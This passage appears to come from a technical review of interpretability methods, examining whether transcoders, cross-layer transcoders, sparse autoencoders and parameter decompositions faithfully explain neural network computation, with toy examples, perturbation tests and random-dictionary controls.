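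Some of the transcoder's features are "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions are close to those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone gave the same similarity of 0.3, while all the others together gave about 0.05. So the features that differ most from neurons, which are the usual reason for training a transcoder, contributed almost nothing to matching the MLP's local behaviour.

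Those other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in the second run, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately. About half of those that recurred were neuron features. In a separate study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing neuron features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects.

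This doesn't prove that the remaining features are false. Some responded to specific word pairs or to the word "red" more cleanly than any neuron did, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts separately. They also tested only tiny changes to the input, and a feature might matter more when the change is larger.

### A transcoder that skips a step

A transcoder has to match the original model after every nonlinear step, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), because a feature can supply a later layer's output without using that layer's input.

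Lange and colleagues demonstrate this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

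If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for g and h. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the layers' outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer took its input from e, f, g and h and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the original neuron. But the CLT had no active features in the second layer and had turned the two-step calculation into a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Another four handled the false cases.

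Intervening between the layers shows the difference. Take a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer, the original network computes i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT's i is still 1, because the feature that produces it was computed from the four inputs before the intervention. Comparing Jacobians would also show the difference, since raising e slightly raises i by the same amount in the original but has no effect on i in the CLT.

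### Why extra decoders are cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that ordinary CLT training encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty, while activating a new feature in that layer always increases it.

In a TopK CLT, which limits only the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors are free. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT instead uses a penalty that depends on the decoders:

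tanh(c ‖Wᵢ‖ zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and Wᵢ is a single vector made by joining all the feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes to four layers with decoder vectors of equal length, ‖Wᵢ‖ is only twice what it would be for one layer, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If c ‖Wᵢ‖ zᵢ is 1 for a feature that writes to one layer, its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing to four layers raises this to tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05.

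A lookup table usually needs far more features than a step-by-step calculation. The original network could extend its method to ten XORs with 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true combination would need 1,024 features. For twenty XORs, the network would need only 41 neurons and the table about a million features. But sparsity penalties count active features rather than total features, and only one feature in the table has to be active at a time. A large CLT can therefore hold many such tables, though not tables for every long calculation in a language model. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, where a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps.

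One remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that one feature writing to four layers is penalised as much as four single-layer features. The researchers had not tested this. In one informal attempt on Qwen 3, the change made little difference to how activity was distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

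### Signs of the same problem in language models

If CLTs replace later steps with early shortcuts, a disproportionate number of their active features should be in the early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. They trained all the PLTs together, as a CLT's layers must be trained, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

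In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B over several dozen prompts, the total contribution to the model's top prediction grew steadily from layer to layer when the graphs were built with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was used instead, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that the CLT skipped a necessary step. A CLT is supposed to replace a series of similar features in successive layers with one early feature, which would also shift activity towards the early layers. In the Gemma comparison, different groups trained the CLT and the PLTs, so some of the difference could come from how each group trained them.

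Shabalin and Piotrowski offer further evidence from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they computed the share of its squared decoder length that went to later layers. The higher this share, the less the feature resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They also found that features unlike neurons contribute little to the Jacobian. Together, these results suggest that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original computation. But they did not measure Jacobians for the CLTs, and a feature that correctly combines neurons from several layers would also be unlike any single neuron. They describe this part of their work as preliminary.

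### Two accounts of a memorised licence

Lange and colleagues then looked for a case where the two tools support different conclusions. The MIT licence, a short text attached to much open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" with nearly 100% confidence.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sell", "sold" or "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. On this account, Gemma applies general rules of grammar, and memorisation only adjusts the result.

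The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers that represent individual tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. If this graph is right, Gemma just looks up the next word of a text it has memorised.

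A researcher who wanted to know how Gemma would continue a slightly altered licence would make different predictions from the two accounts.

The main objection is that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, whereas the researchers knew the Boolean network's because they had set its weights themselves. Gemma may use a lookup table, in which case the CLT is faithful and the PLTs have added steps that don't exist. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

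They reply that the present-tense features behave like a real part of the model. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma could not have memorised. Because the features also work on new text, they are unlikely to be just a step in recalling one document.

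The steering result is good evidence that Gemma's later layers respond to the features' directions, including on the licence itself. It is weaker evidence about how Gemma normally predicts "sell", because the steering pushed the activations past the point of removing the features. Gemma could have both mechanisms, and the lookup could be sufficient when the activations aren't steered.

Every dictionary misses some features, so this CLT's omission could be an ordinary gap. Lange and colleagues argue instead that the sparsity penalty systematically favours CLTs that miss intermediate features. The Boolean network supports this, but one licence example can't show how often it happens in a language model. A later section considers whether the steps matter if the outputs are always right.

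### Shorter paths in a graph

The same ability to write to many layers gives CLTs shorter paths than PLTs (an average of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7), as in the Copenhagen example. The residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying whatever it will need later. Collapsing such chains makes sense because listing each round of amplification separately explains little more.

Besides the amplification, the Copenhagen features in the PLT graph activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these Copenhagen–Denmark interactions. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interactions also occur in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

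Lange and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish the two cases. If several layers are adding to the same feature, they should all write in roughly the same direction, and blocking the signal from one layer to the next should not destroy the behaviour. If one layer computes something new that the next layer uses, the directions will usually differ, and blocking the signal will break the behaviour. In the Boolean network, blocking the connection between the two layers did break the calculation.

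### What perturbation tests measure

Researchers usually check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues ran three kinds of quantitative test, two of them on individual features.

Researchers removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths through the graph, predicted this change better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did. They then compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with how those features changed when it was removed. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72, so connections that the graph ranked as strong tended to be strong in the model too.

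A correlation of rankings can be high even if the predicted sizes are wrong. The comparison also ignored the direction of each effect, because influence scores have no sign. It would not have penalised a graph that identified a strong connection but showed it as excitatory when it was inhibitory.

The third test compared the whole local replacement model with the whole original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations at one token in both models, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. They tried three kinds of changes: a random direction, a feature's encoder direction, and a change to an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test didn't cover effects on where the model attends.

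The cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, given in the first section, came with a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which is large for a single layer. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it.

Larger CLT dictionaries were about as accurate as smaller ones on the direction of the effects, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, and less accurate on their magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in magnitude come partly from fixing the normalisation in the local replacement model, which stops that model from scaling down a large change as the original would. Reconstruction error, the replacement score and the match rate all improve with dictionary size, so a researcher who relied on those measures would conclude that the largest CLT was the most faithful.

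PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had a smaller squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs the error then grew slightly faster, possibly because their paths are longer. This test therefore gives no clear sign that CLTs are less faithful than PLTs. However, it may be unable to detect the skipped steps, because it starts from one set of perturbations and averages the effects over many activations.

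### Effects that are confirmed automatically

The way researchers run perturbation experiments almost guarantees some of the results. Suppose a graph claims that feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C makes the model more likely to output some token. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reduce A's activation, which subtracts some of A's decoder direction from the MLP outputs. They then measure B by applying its encoder to the original model's residual stream.

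If A's decoder direction has a dot product of 0.6 with B's encoder direction, lowering A's activation by 2 lowers B's input by 1.2. This is the same multiplication that produced the edge in the graph. With attention patterns fixed, the result depends almost entirely on the transcoder's weights, so it is weak evidence about the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct effects are almost guaranteed to agree with the graph, and certain to agree if the intervention extends to the layer where B takes its input. Only the later effects, on C and on the output token, test the mechanism.

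In the Boolean network, the CLT's graph has a shortcut, a direct edge from a first-layer feature to the final answer i. Suppressing that feature's contributions to both layers would lower i, as the graph predicts, so the experiment would appear to confirm the lookup table. But setting e to 0 and letting the second layer run normally shows that the real network uses an intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs in ways that made success more likely. They usually changed groups of features together, and for each intervention they tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they typically set them to the negative of their original values, and sometimes to larger negative multiples. They believe their features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why such strong interventions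 are necessary. They describe the validation as very coarse.

Even so, some of the later effects are hard to dismiss. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. It kept the tens digit, as the graph would suggest, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths do seem to be separate, but researchers can't yet predict exactly what removing a digit will do.

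### When several explanations pass

Better perturbation tests would catch more mistakes, but more than one mechanism might still pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list and test all the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

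The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement its steps. An algorithm can compute XOR in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, including matches for both algorithms.

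The second result is more troubling for perturbation tests. Circuits in the first search only had to produce the right outputs, so it is not surprising that many did. The second search required the network to respond correctly to every intervention on an algorithm's intermediate values, and two different algorithms still passed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Several explanations were often equally simple, so choosing the simplest did not always leave just one.

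Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

These counts don't apply directly to transcoders. A transcoder has to reconstruct whole activations, while an explanation in this study could leave out most of the network. Many of the matches also place the same algorithm in different neurons, which is a smaller disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify any part it leaves out.

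Language models also have to do many more things at once than these networks. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates together. The number of valid explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Adding a fifth and sixth gate made no further significant difference.

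## Why perfect faithfulness does not make a decomposition good

Méloux and colleagues had to search small networks for explanations that passed their tests, but we can write down infinitely many exact decompositions of an activation without looking at the network.

### Exact decompositions that explain nothing

The simplest one gives each of the activation's d coordinates two features, one for positive values and one for negative values. For any number x,

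x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

because one of the two terms is zero and the other supplies the value. Doing this for every coordinate gives a dictionary of 2d features, of which at most d are active at once. In the toy example from the first section, the activation (−2, 0.3, 1.5) has three active features. The negative feature for the first coordinate has a strength of 2, and the positive features for the other two have strengths of 0.3 and 1.5. They add up to the activation exactly.

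This identity decomposition only renames the coordinates, yet it has the same form as a ReLU SAE and gets a perfect score on every measure of fidelity. Its FVU and KL divergence are 0, and its loss recovered is 100%. It also passes any perturbation test, since splicing in a reconstruction that always equals the original leaves the network unchanged.

The coordinate axes are not special either. If R is a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, then for a whole activation x

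x = Rᵀ(ReLU(Rx) − ReLU(−Rx)).

For example, the activation (3, 1) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Up to rounding, it also equals 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71). The two sums divide the activation into different parts, but they score the same on any measure of fidelity.

A transcoder can also be exact but uninformative. If an MLP uses ReLU, copying its weights into the transcoder makes every neuron a feature, and both the outputs and the Jacobians match on every input. Rotating the neurons would break this match because ReLU acts on each one separately, but we can make other exact transcoders by adding two features with the same encoder direction and opposite decoder directions. Their contributions always cancel, so the transcoder stays exact even if the new features respond to something the MLP never computes.

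An earlier section described another case, a local replacement model whose features contribute nothing and whose error nodes hold each MLP's whole output. The replacement score would reveal the problem with this model but not with the copied MLP, which has no errors and would get the highest possible score.

Poor fidelity is a reason to reject a decomposition, at least for claims that depend on what it leaves out. But all exact decompositions have perfect fidelity, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

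### Sparsity and the neuron baseline

The usual additional criterion is sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. The identity decomposition of a GPT-2 activation has about 768 active features, compared with 64 for Delisle and Tan's SAEs. Sparsity can also distinguish between rotations. Suppose a network with 100-number activations represents legal text by adding 0.1 to every coordinate. Representing this takes 100 active features if each coordinate is a feature, but only one if a rotation has an axis along that direction. No rotation can have an axis for every concept if there are more concepts than dimensions, so SAEs use larger dictionaries and accept some error.

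Ameisen and colleagues used thresholded neurons as a baseline, which helps to show whether a trained dictionary is worth having. Raising the threshold leaves fewer active neurons and a larger error, so a range of thresholds gives a curve of error against sparsity. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons across the whole curve. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token with an error of 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 with an error of 21.7%.

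The baseline may be too weak because it doesn't compensate for the neurons it removes. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a linear correction, a few active neurons preserved Gemma's outputs better than transcoders did.

An extremely sparse decomposition can also be useless. A dictionary that only lists the data, with one feature for every activation in the dataset, reconstructs every activation perfectly with one active feature per token. No other dictionary could beat it on a plot of error against L0.

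### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace sparsity with description length. They treat a decomposition as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists the active features and their strengths for each token. At a given error, the best decomposition is the one with the shortest total message. If there are D features in the dictionary, the cost per token is at most about

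L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D bits identify a feature and B bits give its strength.

For an open GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 coordinates directly takes 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits. Adding a sign bit for each coordinate, which the SAE's positive strengths don't need, brings this to 6,144 bits. Each active feature takes about three times as many bits as a coordinate, but there are far fewer active features than coordinates.

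Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the coordinates are exact. It is more than slightly unfair, because a dense code can also save bits by allowing some error. By a standard result in information theory, the best code with an error of 7% needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per coordinate, which is 1,473 bits in total, close to the SAE's 1,405. Giving common features shorter codes could reduce the SAE's total too. So these figures don't establish that the sparse description is much shorter than a dense one of equal accuracy.

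The paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits per token for the dictionary that lists every activation, assuming one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. That figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, but the formula adds them, and the sum is 2,006 bits. A real dataset also contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and with a billion stored activations, log₂ D is about 30.

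The per-token formula omits the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, and including them rules this dictionary out. Each entry contains 768 numbers and is used for only one token, so sending the dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token. Sending the SAE's 25,000 entries adds about 0.13 bits per token, because they are spread over the same billion tokens.

Description length can also help decide when to split a feature. Suppose concepts A and B are each present in 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a feature for each. Another has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. They reconstruct equally well, and the three-feature version always has the lower L0 because it never needs two active features. But it doesn't always need fewer bits to specify which features are active. If A and B are independent, the two-feature version takes 0.94 bits per token and the three-feature version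 takes 0.95. If 8% of tokens contain both, the three-feature version takes 0.69 bits, so the split is worthwhile.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal error. The SAEs with the most active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with the fewest learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that many digits share.

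A short description can still be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Every linear decoder meets this requirement, including the identity decomposition's, so description length is still needed to rule out the identity decomposition.

### Conditions on the weights

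Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) with three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
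- Simplicity: each component involves as little computation as possible, which in practice means weight matrices of low rank in few layers.

This kind of faithfulness is stricter than matching outputs, because networks with different weights can behave identically, but it is still easy to satisfy. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful. It is also minimal, since every input needs only one component, but that component isn't simple. Treating each neuron as a component is faithful and simple, but an input may need many of them.

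APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. The paper replaced it with SPD, which needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). SPD and VPD share a fourth condition, that removing any combination of unneeded components must leave the output unchanged.

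Bushnaq and colleagues motivate this condition with a decomposition that meets the other three. It has a simple component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as unneeded on all others. One more component, marked as unneeded on every input, makes the components sum to the network's weights. This decomposition is a lookup table, and building it requires no knowledge of the network's internal steps.

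| Decomposition | Adds up to the weights | Few parts per input | Simple parts | Unneeded parts removable in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network as one part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each neuron as a part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One part per training input, plus a remainder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The lookup table fails the fourth condition because leaving some of the other inputs' components switched on spoils the output. Under the same condition, cancelling pairs, like the one we added to the exact transcoder, make a decomposition less minimal. Both members count as needed because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

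Testing every combination is impossible, so both methods train a second network to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. The component's strength can then be anything from g to 1. SPD tries random strengths within this range. VPD also searches for the strengths that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 components were in use, and each token needed 205 on average. With all the components at full strength, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed components, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The nearly perfect match from summing all the components is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of an explanation, which uses only the needed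 ones.

The decomposition doesn't fully meet the fourth condition either. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths and 40 nats after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit random noise in circuits that the network isn't using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The extra conditions had some of the intended effects. Making the dictionary eight times larger left the number of components in use at 6,500–7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD also performed about equally well whether its components replaced one MLP or all of them, raising the loss by 0.32–0.42. PLTs trained to match the output, using the original model's activations as input, raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested with the same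 kind of input, so a researcher who ran only that test would have preferred them to VPD. But they raised the loss by about 2.9–3.5 when each PLT received activations that the earlier ones had altered.

Simplicity is the hardest condition to define. Bushnaq and colleagues limit each component to a rank-one matrix, which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. They saw signs that some components still combined two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs along the input direction and one for negative inputs. They say a principled measure of simplicity is an open problem.

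### True features with a worse score

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that a smaller error at the same L0 means a better dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that this comparison can lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

One experiment used artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at a time and random correlations between them. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of them, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features with the same L0.

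A two-feature example shows why mixing features can reduce the error. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and half of the activations contain both, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter only the second. If an SAE can activate only one feature at a time, the true dictionary has a squared error of 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the features towards each other, to (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, makes the error 0.2 on every activation. This reduces the average by 60%, but each feature is now a mixture of the two true ones.

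Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. An SAE that starts with the true features will therefore move away from them during training. If two concepts rarely occur together, each one's feature acquires a negative component of the other. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component for Harry Potter. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but many remain correct.

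They propose finding the right L0 by measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since mixtures of the same features resemble one another. In the artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 they chose this way matched the L0 at which the SAE's features best detected known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. That conclusion is less certain than the result on artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model, and an activation may not be a sparse sum of features at all.

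Setting the right L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a harder artificial test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct L0 of 20. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. A TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions, while the other three types found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. One dictionary can therefore contain about five times as many true features as another that explains the same share of the variance.

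### Random dictionaries that score well

With real activations, there are no true features to compare against, so the same paper compares trained SAEs with partly random ones. One control freezes the decoder directions at random values, and another freezes the encoder. A "soft-frozen" control lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

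Trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than the fully frozen controls. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and about 60% for the versions with a frozen encoder or decoder. The gaps were smaller on other measures. For one type of SAE, the best single feature detected a known concept with an accuracy of 0.70 whether the decoder was frozen or the SAE was fully trained.

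The paper also includes a causal test of whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, and soft-frozen SAEs scored up to 0.78.

The strongest results come from the soft-frozen control, which is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. A feature could therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with some true direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Shi and colleagues add that training still adjusts the unfrozen weights and thresholds of every control. They also note that with five features per concept instead of one, trained SAEs scored 3–8% higher than the controls.

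Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that in many settings, SAEs for Pythia models with random weights had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. Good scores for a trained model are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned, even though the reconstructions can be perfectly faithful to the random model.

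### Reconstruction settles before the features do

If training finds the network's own features, two runs with different random starting values should find the same ones. The usual measure of agreement between runs is the average cosine similarity between matched features, as in the earlier comparison of transcoders. Each feature has many chances of an accidental match, so even two random dictionaries score above zero, and the score needs to be compared with that random baseline.

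In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu (2026) compared how long reconstruction error and feature agreement took to level off in SAEs trained on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By then, features from different runs agreed no better than random dictionaries. Agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30. Stopping training when the error levelled off would therefore have produced an accurate reconstruction made of features that another run would not find.

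Longer training also raised agreement in larger models. At one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3–4.7 times the random baseline for every dictionary size tested. But high agreement can be misleading. When Liu reset inactive features during training, the score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of an SAE trained without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

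*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the random baseline. With more training, the features' directions became similar across runs sooner than their activity and effects did. Two features with nearly the same direction may therefore still be active on different tokens.

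VPD's extra conditions don't produce a single decomposition either. For the two vectors that make up each component, the similarity between runs was 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. These figures are similar to or slightly better than those for transcoders trained on the model's output, but well below the 0.81 for PLTs trained on each layer's activations. For VPD's whole components, the similarity was only 0.28.

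### Tests that separate trained from random dictionaries

Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people received something. Replacing an activation with one from a prompt with different names changes the model's answer. The test measures whether editing only a few SAE features can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones.

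This test may succeed where the city test did not because it limits the number of edits. In the city test, researchers trained a mask to choose which features to transfer, so a near-random dictionary could combine many features to approximate the direction it needed. With only a few edits, a dictionary needs individual features that already point in the right direction.

Tests with a known answer also show a large gap between trained and random transformers. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs for a transformer trained on chess games. The SAEs' features could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights. A linear probe on the trained model's activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs had lost some of what the model represented.

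*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding entries in different collections, such as biomedical vocabularies. With a random encoder of the same width and sparsity, the correct match ranked lower on the biomedical tasks than with the trained encoder, and the results were worse than with the original activations. This shows that the trained encoder contributes more than sparsity alone, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the features.

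Doing better than random is still a low standard. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes 15 SAEs of different sizes and sparsities for a model of astronomical images. Changing activations along a direction from any of the 15 steered the model more successfully than a random change of the same size. But 13 of them did worse than steering along the difference between two groups' average activations, which requires no dictionary. Success rates also varied by up to 18.4 percentage points between SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, so a test of one SAE is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

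## How much faithfulness an explanation needs

A dictionary that does better than a random one contains something real about the network, but most conclusions need more support than that.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this kind of intervention as the best available standard for testing an explanation. Such an intervention still supports some claims about the answer much better than others.

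| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Weak evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about Texas | A decoder finds it on text outside its training data | A small error over the whole activation |
| The Texas feature affects this answer | Changing the feature in the original model changes the answer | A strongly active feature |
| Dallas led to Texas, and Texas led to Austin | Changing each step alters the later steps as predicted | A substitute that gives the same answer |
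| Nothing else important contributed | The residual has little effect, even in the worst case | High variance explained |
| The model answers similar questions the same way | Predictions made in advance for new prompts come true | A local replacement model that matches on one prompt |

A claim about an effect, like a claim about presence, can be true even when the reconstruction error is large. To test it, a researcher changes one direction in the original model and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The claim about the path needs more evidence than the California swap, which shows that the model uses the state to choose the city but not that "Dallas" supplied the state. Shi and colleagues warn that one such claim doesn't necessarily imply the next.

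### Claims of absence

The residual matters most for claims that something is absent from an activation, because such claims also cover the part of the activation that the dictionary can't describe.

The usual measures barely change when a dictionary loses features. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took an SAE for a late layer of Llama-3-8B and removed the features that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens, about 17,000 of its 131,072 features. Of the 32-token test sequences, 88.5% would normally have used at least one of the removed features. But when the next most active features took their place, the average loss only rose from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. Most of the removed features may well be unimportant, but an average loss can't rule out that one of them matters a great deal on a few inputs.

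A supervised probe, trained to find one named concept, is a more direct test, but it can also miss features. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both features are present, and explains 99% of the variance of each when p is 1%. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

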